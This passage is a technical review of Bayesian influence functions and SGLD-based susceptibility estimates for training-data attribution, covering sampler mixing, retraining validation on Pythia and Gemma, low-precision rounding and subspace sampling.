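The best available evidence on this question comes from retraining tests by Kreer and colleagues, though they used much smaller networks. For each of five random seeds, they retrained their two-million-weight image classifier on 100 random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and scored each attribution method on how well it predicted the resulting losses.

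The BIF matched EK-FAC, the strongest competing method. It did slightly better with small sets of training images and slightly worse with large ones, but the difference with large sets was within the margin of error. Both methods did consistently better than GradSim and TRAK, which compares compressed gradients after correcting for curvature.

In this test, the tether outweighed the loss wherever the curvature was below 50. The BIF still outperformed GradSim, which suggests that samples can contain useful information that gradients don't, even when the tether is fairly stiff.

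A comparison on a larger image classifier, Inception-v1, fits this reading. The BIF implied that training on oranges helps with a picture of a lemon, while EK-FAC implied that it hurts. The BIF also gave few strongly negative correlations. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the methods respond to different levels of a hierarchy, with the BIF grouping lemons and oranges as fruit. The curvature term could also explain these results, because it is positive whenever both losses curve mostly upwards, so it pushes correlations up and can reverse the sign of a weak negative one.

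The scores in the CIFAR-10 test varied substantially between seeds, although those of the BIF and EK-FAC rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general miss part of the true effect of training examples.

The BIF did worse on text, where it fell behind even GradSim on the fine-tuned Pythia-14M. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling, but the number of weights can hardly be the reason, because they varied only the roughly 400,000 attention weights, which is fewer than in the image classifier.

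Slow mixing doesn't obviously explain the BIF's lower score either. With plain SGLD, flat directions would relax in 20 steps at the published settings, and each chain discarded 150 steps before recording 300 draws. Random error is a more plausible explanation. Each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.13. If the true correlations between texts varied by only about 0.09, independent errors of that size could lower a score from GradSim's 0.198 to the BIF's 0.110. About 20 times as many draws would remove most of this loss, so longer runs with the same sampler would test the explanation.

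### Runs above one billion parameters

The table compares chain lengths with relaxation times for three runs on larger models. For the two Pythia runs, the relaxation times assume plain SGLD. Kreer and colleagues prefer the RMSProp version, which would relax faster if its constant a were small.

| Run | Step size | nβ | γ | Relaxation time, flat directions | Draws and steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
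| Kreer and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, related words | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,000 | 7,000 | 360 steps | 1,000 draws, one per step |
| Kreer and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B, speed test | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 300 | 1,300 steps | 500 draws, one per step |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 10⁻⁶ after start-up | 300 | 50,000 | 40 steps | 100 draws, 3,000 steps |

In the speed test, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but its chains had no burn-in and were shorter than half a relaxation time. With plain SGLD, the average variance along flat directions would have been about 30% of the target. Longer chains would reduce the BIF's speed advantage. Kreer and colleagues call their settings conservative because fewer draws already gave interpretable results, but getting interpretable results is a weaker requirement than sampling the correct distribution.

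The evidence on Pythia-2.8B is qualitative. Besides translations, the words with the most strongly correlated losses included numerals and their spellings, such as "3" and "three", and near-synonyms, such as "objectives" and "goals". Independent noise would not produce such pairs, so the samples contain information about the model, but gradient dot products might produce the same pairs.

The results for whole texts were poor. Kreer and colleagues looked for the training texts with the most influence on an answer in which an AI assistant describes its objective function. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found texts with an obvious connection to the answer. The BIF's top texts mostly shared common words with it. The BIF did give more consistent results across settings, while EK-FAC's results sometimes changed even when they repeated it with the same settings. Nobody retrained a model of this size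 to check which method was right.

Gordon and colleagues ran longer chains of 16,000 steps on Pythia-1.4B, but varied only one attention head at a time. In Ji and colleagues' Pythia-1B runs, the weights moved too far rather than too little.

### Retraining as indirect validation for Gemma

The Gemma run is the best-tested of the three because Wang and colleagues retrained their model. They aimed for a higher loss on the easy benchmark items, where style agrees with correctness, and a lower loss on the hard ones, where style misleads. They then used the susceptibilities to weight each training pair. Retraining raised accuracy on the hard items by 14.2 points and lowered it on the easy ones by 14.0 points, both as intended, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

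The success was partly a result of tuning. Wang and colleagues tried several targets and reweighting strengths, and consulted the same benchmark and a second one when choosing among them. The reweighting was also far too strong for a first-order prediction to apply. It gave 5.3% of the pairs negative weights, which they implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They therefore claim only that the susceptibilities supplied a useful direction.

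More specific checks support the scores themselves. OffsetBias, a part of the training data built to counteract style bias, should make a model rely less on style, and its average susceptibilities had the signs this predicts in every domain except code. The susceptibilities also evidently capture more than answer length, because reweighting by length alone overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on hard items than on easy ones, and hurt performance much more on the second benchmark.

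A side effect of the reweighting provided another check on the scores. Accuracy on easy items with alarming but harmless questions fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues noticed that the reweighting had strongly downweighted 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. When they reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points, which showed that the scores had identified examples that affected the model.

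None of these tests distinguishes an accurate posterior covariance from a gradient dot product, or from a moderately biased sample that ranks examples similarly. The reported error of ±1.2 points on the main result doesn't resolve this either, because it comes from retraining with five seeds, whereas the sampled weights came from one calculation.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) objects that a susceptibility describes an average over a posterior around the current weights, not what happens when training continues. The framework therefore cannot be used to compare random variation between continued runs with the differences between checkpoints. Measuring how reproducible the response is would require repeating the training, because rerunning the sampler with new random numbers would only measure how reproducible the estimate is.

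### What the consistency theorem assumes

*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves a theorem that might seem to answer these doubts. Researchers compute susceptibilities from a finite dataset but want their values for the full data distribution. The theorem states that the difference between the covariance for the dataset and the covariance for the distribution goes to zero as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. It holds for degenerate models, where approximations based on the Hessian fail.

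But the theorem concerns exact averages over the posterior. Elliott and Murfet state that they do not address the bias SGLD adds, so the result does not show whether a chain has mixed. The theorem also assumes a compact region of weights and places conditions on how much the losses vary between examples.

The Gemma run is also far from the theorem's limit in another respect. As nβ grows with a fixed prior, the loss eventually outweighs the prior. With γ = 50,000, the loss does so in a direction of curvature 1 only when nβ is well above 50,000, and the run used nβ = 300. The run came closer to meeting the condition on β, which was about 0.004.

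Knowing that the difference between the two covariances goes to zero is also a weak guarantee in some models. In a quadratic bowl, both covariances shrink in proportion to 1/(nβ), so their difference can go to zero while the relative error stays large. The relative error matters for ranking training examples.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can cancel some of a sampler's moves, and the drift is the part most easily lost. In the Gemma run, the tether pulls a typically displaced weight back by only about 0.0001 per step, which for many weights is less than the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers.

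The injected noise keeps rounding from erasing the drift if it is large enough compared with the gap between adjacent values a weight can take. At a step size of 10⁻⁶, the noise moves a weight by about 0.001. If the gap is much smaller than that, the drift slightly changes the odds of rounding up or down, so its average effect survives. If the gap is much larger, nearly every update rounds to zero and leaves the weight unchanged.

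Wang and colleagues trained in bfloat16 but do not state the sampler's precision. If the sampler also stored the weights in bfloat16, the effect on a flat direction would depend on the size of the weights.

| Size of weight | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Share of steps that move the weight | Final variance relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.0020 | 33% | 1.3 |
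| 0.7 | 0.0039 | 5% | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.0078 | 0.01% | not reached in 3,000 steps |

Most weights in a large language model are small enough to move normally. Exceptions could include the scaling factors in normalization layers, which are few but affect every output of their layer. A chain that leaves them frozen does not sample the intended distribution.

The safest remedy is to keep the weights in 32-bit numbers and convert them to 16 bits only for the forward and backward passes. The stored copy takes two more bytes per weight than a 16-bit copy would, and the converted copy needs memory too. Random rounding, which rounds up or down with probabilities that preserve the average, keeps the drift correct but adds noise. At these settings, it would make the total noise variance about six times too large for a weight of 1.5.

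Programs should also compute and store losses in 32 bits, even if the network runs in 16. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.016 apart, so at nβ = 72,000 a typical rounding error in the loss shifts an LLC reading by more than 300.

### Sampling in a subspace

Weight-restricted sampling can also make a very large model easier to handle. Kreer and colleagues used it in all their language experiments. In the speed test, they varied the attention weights and also the MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately.

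Freezing weights cannot make the stability limit stricter, because the steepest direction within a subspace is never steeper than the steepest in the full space. The bound on the relaxation time at the same γ therefore cannot get worse. However, the samples carry no information about effects that pass through the frozen weights.

When the tether dominates, it may be enough to sample in a subspace of s random directions. After rescaling, the gradient dot products within the subspace are correct on average, with an error of about 1/√s times the product of the gradient lengths, or 1% for 10,000 directions. This saves memory, but the number of draws still limits accuracy, so it doesn't remove the random error that may have hurt the BIF on Pythia-14M.

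Low-rank adapters are a more common kind of subspace. An adapter freezes a large weight matrix and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and rank 8, A and B have 65,536 weights in total, 1/256 as many as the full matrix.

Sampling only an adapter changes the geometry of the problem as well as its size. An adapter usually starts with B at zero and A random, so changing A alone has no effect on the output, but the curvature along B depends on A. The loss x²y² has the same geometry along the line y = 0, where changing x leaves the loss at zero but changes the curvature in y. The adapter has this geometry whatever the shape of the original model's loss. The tether also acts on A and B separately, so the same change to the full matrix can incur a small or large penalty depending on how the two factors produce it. An LLC or covariance from such a chain therefore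 describes the adapter, not the full network.

According to Elliott and Murfet, the usual susceptibility estimator for a component combines averages from two distributions, one in which only the component varies and one in which all the weights do. Restricting sampling to the component helps only the first chain mix, and the chain over all the weights still has to mix too. The estimator also drops a factor that compares the total mass of the two distributions. For a single component, this rescales the scores of all training examples equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but it makes the sizes of scores from different components hard to compare.
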